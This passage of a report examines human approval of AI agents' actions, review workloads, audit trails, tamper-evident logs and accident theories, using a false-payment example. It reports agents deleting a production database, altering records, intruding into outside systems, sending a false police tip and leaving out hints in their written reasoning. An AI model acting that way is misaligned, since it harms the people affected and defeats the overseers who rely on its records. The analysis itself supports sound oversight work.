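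Anthropic also reports that the testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so the human reviewers would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it has an interest in agents that run without interruption. The testers had no projects of their own at risk. People who approve quickly probably also get through more requests, so part of the decline may come from who reached the fiftieth request rather than from fatigue. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions does not keep them safe. But he notes that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent verification of Anthropic's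 wider security claims.

All these rates come from planted errors or selected tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks like these. A manager who knows the suppliers and is accountable for the money may do better than a paid tester. But real errors are rarer than planted ones, which could make the manager do worse.

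### How often people approve, interrupt or let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users of its agent Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it stops or the user interrupts it.

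Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who have turned off approvals have few ways to correct the agent other than interrupting it. Users' reasons for interrupting were also mostly practical. In 32% of cases they wanted to add missing technical context or correct something, and in 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous actions people stop.

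Anthropic reports that by August users were approving 97% of individual permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. About 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about certain types of command.

Users approved 97% of the agent's individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The gap suggests that many people read plans but click through individual requests. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, since people may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

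Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, so the mode may not explain the whole difference.

In the blog post on agent identity discussed earlier, NIST calls this problem consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which an intruder repeatedly sends login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one to make them stop. Once approval becomes a reflex, it also loses its value as evidence, because the records show that a person authorised an action they never considered. NIST mentions "flight plans" as a possible remedy, in which a person approves a set of planned actions together.

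Outside Claude Code, many companies still limit how much agents do without human involvement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its API. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, probably in part because people don't have time to approve every step of a long task.

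### One reviewer and 600 requests

Suppose one reviewer has 420 working minutes a day and receives 600 requests:

420 × 60 ÷ 600 = 42 seconds for each request

A reviewer who has seven hours to check 600 requests can spend 42 seconds on each. That is long enough to compare a name and an amount, but not to read the order and phone the head of facilities. If a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer has time for only 140. Checking all 600 would take 30 hours, which is more than four reviewers could do in that time.

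Tomašev and colleagues use the management term "span of control" for the number of agents that one person can reliably oversee. That number depends on the task, and it can also depend on the agent in ways a company would not expect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If those shares applied here, the reviewer would have to check 235 requests a day for one system or 178 for the other, and would not have time to do either.

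The company must therefore choose where to spend the 420 minutes. Assume that 12 of the 600 requests are wrong, that a three-minute check catches 80% of errors, and that a 42-second glance catches 15%. The 15% is close to the result of Anthropic's experiment, and the 80% is generous.

| Method | Errors caught per day | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything for 42 seconds | 1.8 of 12 | Obvious mistakes in any request | Anything that takes longer to find |
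| Review the 140 riskiest requests properly | 7.2 of 12, if they include 9 of the errors | Errors of kinds the company expects | Errors in requests that look safe |
| Review a random 140 properly | 2.2 of 12 | A fair sample of all errors | Most individual errors |
| Approve whole plans in advance | Depends on how many errors the plans reveal | A wrong aim, supplier or method, before work starts | Errors that arise as the agent carries out the plan |
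| Monitor the work and interrupt | Depends on how fast the agent acts | Unusual patterns, such as a burst of payments | A single harmful act that takes seconds |

Reviewing by risk catches the most here, but only because the example assumes that the company can tell which requests are risky. If its rules were no better than chance, this method would do no better than the random sample. To test the rules, the company could have the reviewer check, for example, the 120 riskiest requests and 20 random ones from the other 480. If three of those 480 are wrong each day, the 20 random checks would find two or three of the missed errors in a month of 20 working days, so the company would need several months to judge its rules.

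Plan approval gives the reviewer more time for each decision. If the 600 requests belong to 30 plans of 20 steps each, the reviewer has 14 minutes per plan. Plan approval works only if the system then keeps the agent to the approved plan. Otherwise, the reviewer may approve a good plan to pay the repair firm, and the agent may later take a new account number from an email.

Monitoring suits slow work whose effects people can undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the work, because reviewing only the output does not reliably catch errors. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and someone watching would probably not have understood what was happening until it was over.

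### What happened to review when output doubled

One software company had to make this choice. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests (code changes the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The study attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, but could not determine how much of the rest came from AI.

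Review did not keep up:

| Measure | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes more than tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

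Yet the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, so some of the lost review may have been catching little that mattered. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They consider these results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

Reversion is still a poor measure of review. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and they may fix it with another change instead. A revert rate also misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain, and it doesn't measure how serious a fault was. If the company now accepts many more small, safe changes, the rate can fall even as the number of bad changes grows. The number of reverts per developer did rise, though more slowly than the number of changes.

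The measure also can't separate the author's work from the reviewer's. If agents write almost perfect code, a reviewer who approves everything will have an excellent record. For the same reason, the invoice company shouldn't judge its managers by how many payments it later recovers, especially since suppliers rarely report overpayments. It would learn more by planting a few false invoices and counting how many the managers reject, or by having someone carefully repeat a random sample of their reviews.

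He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The company they studied was unusually well prepared for AI and did not limit spending on it, so its gains in output may be larger than those elsewhere. A company with fewer reviewers to spare might lose human review even faster.

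### Which actions should wait for a person

Organisations have good reason to ask people for approval less often. Most requests are harmless, people approve nearly all of them, and in Anthropic's experiment those who had already seen many requests were the least likely to refuse a dangerous one. Slow approvals also tempt staff to avoid them. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that Amazon's cloud business held with 154 executives. At some of their companies, a two-week experiment could wait a month for approval, and some teams had stopped asking. People would be more likely to refuse when it matters if they received fewer requests, each with the original documents and enough time to read them.

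One could go further and abolish approval, given how poorly people performed in these experiments. A simple calculation shows why that would be a mistake for large losses that nobody can reverse. Let *p* be the chance that a request is wrong, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of the review. On average, the review is worth its cost if

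*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Assuming a 2% chance that the €18,000 repair invoice is false and the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, a review saves €49 on average. Three minutes of a reviewer's time might cost €3, so even a poor reviewer is worth having here. If the agent is only saving a draft letter that would take €20 of work to replace, the same review saves about five cents.

The calculation leaves out the effect of one approval on the next. If every additional request makes the reviewer less attentive, asking about the draft letter lowers *q* for the €18,000 payment. The arguments for fewer approvals and for mandatory approval of irreversible acts therefore support each other, because a company that stops asking about drafts can keep its reviewers more attentive to payments. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

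How much time this takes depends on the work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API appeared irreversible. At that rate, about five of the 600 requests would be irreversible, and the reviewer could spend an hour on each and still have time for a random sample. But nearly half of all the actions Anthropic studied were in software engineering, where people can undo most changes. In a payments department, almost every final step sends money out of the company.

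Such a department can reduce the number of irreversible acts instead of trying to review them all. If it holds small payments until the evening, anyone who spots a mistake during the day can still cancel the payment. The delay helps only if someone checks the queue before the bank sends the money.

Even when approvals are rare, people can start giving them out of habit, particularly if the agent is nearly always right. Dissanayake and colleagues mention one remedy, cognitive forcing functions, which make people think about a problem before or while they see the AI's answer. The manager might have to enter the amount and account number from the original documents before seeing the agent's version. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it is practical only if the company has already removed most other requests.

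## Tracing actions and assigning responsibility

Even an attentive manager will sometimes approve a bad payment, and the company then has to work out what happened. Suppose it sends the €18,000 for the repairs to a fraudster. An email that seemed to come from the repair firm gave a new account number, and the invoice agent copied that number into the entry. The agent's summary did not mention the change. The manager relied on that summary to approve the payment, and the treasurer released it. Three weeks later, the repair firm asks why it has not been paid.

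### Cause, authority and accountability

People who ask who was responsible for such a payment may be asking any of three questions, which need different evidence:

| Question | Where to look | Answer for the false payment |
|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | What would have happened if one thing had been different | The email, the agent's use of the number in it, and the lack of any comparison with the supplier file |
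| Who had authority over it? | Permissions, delegations and approvals at the time | The clerk over the entry, the manager over the approval, the treasurer over the release, and the administrator over the agent's instructions |
| Who must answer for it? | Job descriptions, contracts and the law | The manager for the approval, the finance director for the process, and the company to the repair firm |

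The fraudster caused the payment without having any authority over it. The finance director may have to explain why the process allowed someone to change a bank account by email, even if they did nothing that day. The company will normally still owe the repair firm €18,000, whatever its investigation finds.

When Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, the company treated cause and accountability separately. According to CyberScoop, a partner's setup error had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a culture of blameless postmortems, which are reviews that look for causes without punishing whoever made a mistake, so that people have less reason to hide what they know. If a company stops there,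 nobody may bear any consequences. It can avoid this by finding the causes first and deciding separately who is accountable.

### What an audit trail has to record

An audit trail is the set of records an investigator uses to establish what was done, who did it and on what authority. The trail for the false payment needs at least seven fields. The table shows what they might contain when the agent has its own identity, and what remains when it uses the clerk's login.

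| Field | Agent with its own identity | Agent using the clerk's login |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The clerk, at 10.02 | The clerk |
| Agent and version | The invoice agent, with its model and version 14 of its instructions | Nothing |
| Delegated authority | Permission to create an entry for order 4471, until 10.12 | Everything the clerk may do |
| Data read | The order, the invoice and the email with the new account number | Files that the clerk's account opened |
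| Action | The agent created the entry with the new account number | The clerk's account created the entry with the new account number |
| Approver | The manager, at 11.30, without opening the invoice | The manager, at 11.30, without opening the invoice |
| Result | The bank sent the money at 16.05 | The bank sent the money at 16.05 |

If the agent uses the clerk's login, an honest clerk can't show that the agent entered the account number, and a dishonest clerk can blame the agent. The problem is worse if the agent also uses the manager's login, because a manager may not have been involved in the approval. The delegation tokens described earlier avoid this if the accounting system saves the names of both the agent and the person it acts for.

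The missing version number also makes it harder to check other payments. If version 14 of the instructions was the first to let the agent take account numbers from emails, the company has to find every invoice the agent handled under that version. But invoices the agent entered under the clerk's login look the same as the ones the clerk typed. An investigator might pick them out by comparing entry times with the agent's log, if that log is complete and the two systems' clocks agree.

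The "data read" field is the hardest to keep, because full copies take up space and may contain salaries or passwords. A company may prefer to store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the document does. It can use the hash to check which version of an email the agent read, but it can't recover the email from the hash if the original is gone.

### The agent's account of its own reasons

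These records are needed even if the agent can explain why it used the new account number, because its explanation is weak evidence. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database gave a fluent explanation, but a language model produces explanations the same way it produces other text, by predicting what plausibly comes next. It may have no access to whatever determined the earlier action, and a question such as "Why did you ignore the supplier file?" suggests an answer.

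Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, because it can't be an excuse made up afterwards, but it may also be incomplete. In their 2025 paper "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but a company would need evidence about its own agent before relying on its written reasoning.

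Rerunning the task is a stronger test of cause. The company restores the same version of the agent and the same data, then runs the task 20 times with the email and 20 times without it. If the wrong account number appears in 18 of the first 20 runs and none of the others, the email made the difference. Repetition is necessary because an agent may act differently each time. The company also needs an audit trail that records the exact version and data, and it has to run the test soon because suppliers retire old models.

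The agent's explanation can still help investigators decide what to test. If it mentions an email, they know which document to remove first.

### What tamper-evident logs can and cannot prove

Both people and AI agents may tamper with records. A person may do it to hide a false payment. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents that altered records or mislabelled transcripts. An agent should therefore not have permission to edit the log of its own actions.

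A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible by chaining the records together. For each record *r*ᵢ, the system computes a hash from the record and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

If someone edits record 500 of 10,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside that person's control, such as its auditor. The auditor can then detect any later change to the records that hash covers. That person could still change newer records undetected until the auditor receives the next hash.

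If the agent writes "approved by the manager" when nobody approved anything, the chain will preserve that false statement just as it would a true one. The chain also doesn't show when an event was never logged, because the omission leaves no gap. The company can catch some omissions by comparing the log with the bank statement, which lists every payment whether or not the agent recorded it.

Li and Xia separate six questions about such evidence. Suppose the company sends its signed log to the bank to support a claim for the €18,000:

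| Question | Does a signed, unaltered log settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the log come from the company? | Yes, if the signing key is safe |
| Has anyone changed it since the company signed it? | Yes |
| Do the fields follow the agreed format and meaning? | No, but the bank can check this |
| Does the bank's policy accept this kind of evidence? | No |
| Is there enough evidence for the decision? | No, because the log may leave something out |
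| What are the legal consequences? | No, these depend on contracts and the law |

The bank also has to consider who kept the log. In Li and Xia's example, a cloud provider receives a valid request from a customer's agent but can't see the employee's original instruction. The customer can supply a log, but the provider is trying to verify the customer's own version of events. Li and Xia propose that each organisation sign statements about what it observed itself, and they would keep conflicting statements side by side instead of merging them into one verdict. They have yet to build or test this design, but the principle is easy to apply on a small scale. The company's payment gateway, its email server and the bank can each supply a record of the false payment, and the agent could not have written any of these records.

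### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A good log is useful only once somebody reads it, which can take months even at a company that develops AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models on real websites and servers. In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

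*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the tip went out on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable.

The model had been carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". That omission helped cause the false tip, as did the model's decision to submit it. Anthropic had authority over the test and also had to explain the result to the police.

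The police who received the tip did not raise the alarm either. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them, then found it in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it found minimal. That seems fair for this case, but the spam label that kept the tip from investigators was not one of Anthropic's controls.

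Other cases took longer to find or report. A Claude model submitted an incomplete form on another government website in May, and models submitted 19 more in August, but Anthropic did not notify officials until early October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an intrusion in January that the company found only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did, but missed the set that contained the intrusion.

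Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known intrusions again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

An ordinary company can estimate its own delay. If it checks a random share *s* of payments and a fault produces *k* false payments a day, the average wait until the first one appears in the sample is roughly

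1 ÷ (*s* × *k*) days

With a 1% sample, a reviewer who recognises false payments on sight will take 100 days on average to find one if there is one a day, and about ten days if there are ten a day. A single false payment, like the one to the fraudster, has a 99% chance of not being sampled. The company therefore also needs targeted checks, such as a daily list of payments to accounts that changed in the past month, and an easy way for suppliers to complain.

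*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests, and that US officials said AI companies must notify those affected by such incidents. A company that discloses incidents looks worse than one that never searched its transcripts. Before taking a supplier's lack of reported incidents as a sign of safety, an employer should ask how the supplier looks for them.

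### Moral crumple zones

Once investigators have the records, the last person to handle the payment usually stands out. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones" describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system that produced it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

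One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish points out that years of automated flying had given the pilots little practice for this situation, and that they then received confusing information in the cockpit. The pilots made mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the people who designed the automation and the training.

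The manager who approved the false payment may be in the same position. If 600 requests arrived that day, the manager had 42 seconds for each. The summary also omitted the new account number. The approval record contains the manager's name but not the workload. Disciplining the manager would give the company an explanation, but the next manager would still have 42 seconds per request and summaries that omit new account numbers.

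The concept can also be used to excuse carelessness. A manager who had only ten requests a day to review, the original documents and a warning about the changed account had real control, and ought to answer for ignoring the warning. Elish's evidence comes from case studies, so it shows how misplaced blame arises but not how often. People often disagree mainly about whether a person was careless or had no real chance to prevent the failure, as Amazon and its critics did over the Kiro incident, which the next section examines. The tests of a reviewer's information, skill, time, power and incentives help to decide this, but only if the company ran them before the failure.

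### Who had the power to prevent the payment

A fair way to assign responsibility is to ask what each party could have done to prevent the harm:

| Who might answer | What they could have done | Problem with holding them alone responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The user, here the clerk | Worded the task narrowly and checked the entry | The clerk can't change the agent's instructions or permissions |
| The agent's named owner | Stopped the agent from taking account numbers from emails, or switched it off | The owner may be an owner in name only, without the time or rights to do this |
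| The manager | Refused the payment | The manager comes late in the process and may see only a summary |
| The deploying organisation | Changed the permissions, the workload or the choice of agent | A fine paid by the company may not affect the people who made those choices |
| The supplier of the agent | Made the model more resistant to instructions in emails, and warned customers about the weakness | The supplier does not control the company's bank connection or approvals |

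Some parties can also prevent an error with less work than others. If a manager spends three minutes checking the account number on each of 10,000 invoices a year, the checks take 500 hours. A programmer might need a week to make the gateway compare each number with the supplier file. Economists who study law use the term "least-cost avoider" for the party that can avoid a harm at the lowest cost. They often argue that this party should bear the loss, because it then has a reason to prevent the harm. Here that party is the organisation, because it decides whether the programmer spends a week on the automated check.

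The organisation should therefore answer to outsiders such as the repair firm, which can't know who configured the agent. But individuals may take less care if the organisation always pays, and a supplier may sell a carelessly made product if its customers bear every loss. So the organisation still needs to divide responsibility internally and bargain with the supplier over who bears losses.

The named owner should answer for the agent's permissions and for watching its work, but only if they have the power to restrict or stop it. The manager should answer for approvals they had a real chance to refuse, and the clerk for the task they gave the agent. The supplier should answer for faults that customers can't find, such as an unannounced change of model. Small customers may struggle to get this into a contract, which gives them a reason to narrow the agent's permissions, which they control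 themselves.

### Which laws and guidance cover internal agents

Legal duties don't always follow the power to prevent harm, and they cover fewer internal agents than one might expect.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Internal agents covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Adopted, but not yet applicable | Agents in high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sections 302 and 404 | In force | Agents that affect financial reporting at companies that file reports with the US securities regulator |
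| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance | Any agent that an organisation deploys, whether it built or bought it |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or has it developed under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must inform affected workers before using the system at work.

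These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly provided more time and left the Act's deeper problems unsolved.

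The stand-alone uses include employment, education and credit assessment. An agent that ranks job applicants or evaluates employees is therefore likely to be high-risk, while one that only matches invoices to orders is not. The invoice agent could become high-risk if the company used it to score clerks by their error rates and based promotions on the scores. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. The company would then be responsible for designing the oversight as well as carrying it out.

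Article 26 sensibly ties the duty of oversight to authority, which gives some protection against moral crumple zones. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch, so a company could appoint a trained person with a stop button and still not know whether the oversight works. Six months of logs may also not cover a fraud discovered in the next annual audit.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act does not mention AI, but its requirements apply whether or not a company uses AI agents. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them, and must tell the auditors about significant weaknesses. Section 404 requires management to assess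 the company's internal control over financial reporting every year. At many larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on it.

These rules cover the invoice agent if the company is listed in the United States, because the agent's entries end up in the accounts, but they don't cover an agent that books meeting rooms. One false payment of €18,000 would be too small to distort a large company's accounts, but management would have to assess whether the weakness behind it could allow much larger ones. The two officers can't pass their certification to an agent or its supplier. Many ask managers below them to sign similar statements, which can shift the blame back to people who never chose the agent.

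Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users to use it responsibly. It also advises them to divide responsibilities clearly among their staff and with suppliers, and to define which actions need human approval. This guidance fits the invoice agent better than the AI Act does, but companies are not legally required to follow it. Organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do under the laws that already apply to the activity.

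If the company that paid the fraudster is European and not listed in the United States, neither the AI Act's oversight duties nor Sarbanes-Oxley covers its invoice agent. The repair firm can still claim its €18,000 under the contract, but the company's own rules largely determine who inside it has to explain the loss.

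## Agent failures studied as organisational accidents

A company can decide who is accountable for the €18,000 it sent to a fraudster without knowing why a clerk, a manager and a treasurer all let the payment through. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked similar questions about accidents in power stations, ships and spacecraft. Their theories are useful for studying failures of AI agents because they explain how competent people with working equipment can together cause a disaster.

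### Four theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. "The system caused the accident, not the operators", he wrote (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He blamed two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions that people cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. Perrow argued that a system with both will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. An agent can add both to an invoice process because it links the email server to the accounts and acts within seconds.

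The psychologist James Reason studied how accidents get through defences. His paper *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) separates active failures, which do harm at once, from latent failures, which may lie dormant for years. If a manager approves a false invoice, that is an active failure, while the decision two years earlier not to check changes of bank account is a latent one. Reason cites an analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants, in which operators initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes. Many of the others came from maintenance or from management decisions.

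People often draw Reason's theory as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident passing through when the holes line up. Kroll, Smart and colleagues object in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that this model assumes failures are random. The objection applies more to the picture than to Reason's paper, in which a single management decision can weaken several defences at once.

Jens Rasmussen and Diane Vaughan studied how organisations drift into danger. Rasmussen, an engineer, argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes everyday work towards the limit of what is safe. One of his cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) explains that different people had decided on the ship's design, the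 harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision could seem correct on its own, and nobody knew how they would combine.

The sociologist Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, so the damage came to seem acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It could also happen to a manager who stops opening the original invoices during a busy week, finds that nothing goes wrong, and never starts again.

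Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. On this view, a system is safe as long as someone or something keeps it within certain limits. After the false payment, the four theories would send an investigator to different places:

| Theory | How accidents happen | What to look for after the false payment |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Unexpected interactions spread faster than people can respond | How an email could change a payment, and how long anyone had to step in |
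| Reason | Old weaknesses in the defences combine with a new mistake | Who decided that new account numbers needed no check |
| Rasmussen and Vaughan | Small departures from safe practice become normal | When managers stopped opening the original invoices, and why |
| Leveson | Nobody enforces a limit that keeps the system safe | Who should have blocked payments to unconfirmed accounts, and what they knew |

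All four could be right about the same payment. Leveson's has the practical advantage of a step-by-step method.

### STAMP and control structures

Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* sets out her theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It covers accidents in which no part fails. Leveson and colleagues give the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. Similarly, a company can pay a fraudster even though the agent followed its instructions, a manager approved an invoice below the limit and a gateway confirmed a valid approval.

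To find such problems, an analyst draws a control structure, which shows who directs and constrains whom and what information returns to each controller. For the invoice process, from top to bottom, it might contain:

- the finance director, who sets the payment rules and the managers' workload, and receives a monthly report
- the administrator, who writes the agent's instructions, and receives error logs
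- the manager, who approves or refuses payments, and receives the agent's summaries
- the agent, which creates entries and prepares payments, and receives invoices, emails and replies from the accounting system
- the payment gateway, which releases or blocks money, and receives approvals and the bank's confirmations

Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of whatever it controls. Thomas (2013) points out in a set of lecture slides that accidents often occur when that picture is wrong. The manager who approved the false payment believed the money was going to the usual account, because the summary did not mention the new number. A better summary could have corrected that belief, but more training would not have.

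### STPA before an accident, CAST after one

STAMP has two main methods. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for inadequate control before anything has gone wrong, and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) looks for it behind an accident that has already happened. Thomas (2020) divides STPA into four steps:

1. Choose the losses to prevent, such as money paid to a fraudster, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a payment addressed to an account nobody has confirmed.
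2. Draw the control structure.
3. Take each control action in turn and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could make each unsafe action happen.

The third step uses a fixed list of four types:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example with an agent |
|---|---|
| A necessary action does not happen | The invoice agent does not hold a payment after the supplier's account number changes |
| An action happens that is unsafe in the circumstances | The agent at PocketOS deletes the production database |
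| An action happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The invoice agent sends a payment before the manager has approved it |
| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | A coding project at Amazon keeps using a paid AI model for months |

*Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an Amazon coding-agent project that cost $1.8 million, which nobody noticed for nearly five months. Starting a coding agent is not unsafe, but the loss grew because nobody who would have stopped it learned of the cost.

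CAST starts from the control structure as it was on the day of the accident. For each controller, the investigator asks what it should have done, what it did, what it knew, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator then looks for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed, and recommends improvements. The method can be used even when no machine has broken. In an MIT thesis, Braden Brower used it to study sailors' welfare during the long overhaul of an American aircraft carrier, and found flaws in how the Navy managed the risks.

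### Amazon, the *Financial Times* and Kiro

Amazon's dispute with the *Financial Times* over its coding agent, Kiro, is a good case for CAST because the two sides blamed different parts of the control structure. In December 2025, an interruption hit Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they spend on cloud computing. According to GeekWire, the interruption affected one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China.

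In February 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". No second person had to approve this. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this and another outage were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon quickly published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a broader set of permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users change that setting.

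| Point | *Financial Times* | Amazon | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro was involved | Yes | Yes, by "coincidence" | No |
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Yes, according to its sources | Does not address this in its rebuttal | Unconfirmed |
| The engineer's role was too broad | Gives this as Amazon's explanation | Yes | No |
| The change needed a second person's approval | No | Does not say, but has since made peer review mandatory | Apparently not |
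| Length of the interruption | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Partly |
| Main cause | The AI tool | The misconfigured role | Yes |
| A second AI-related outage at AWS | Yes | No | Yes |

Amazon called the newspaper's claim about a second outage "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Both sides therefore agree that the event happened but disagree about which part of the company it affected.

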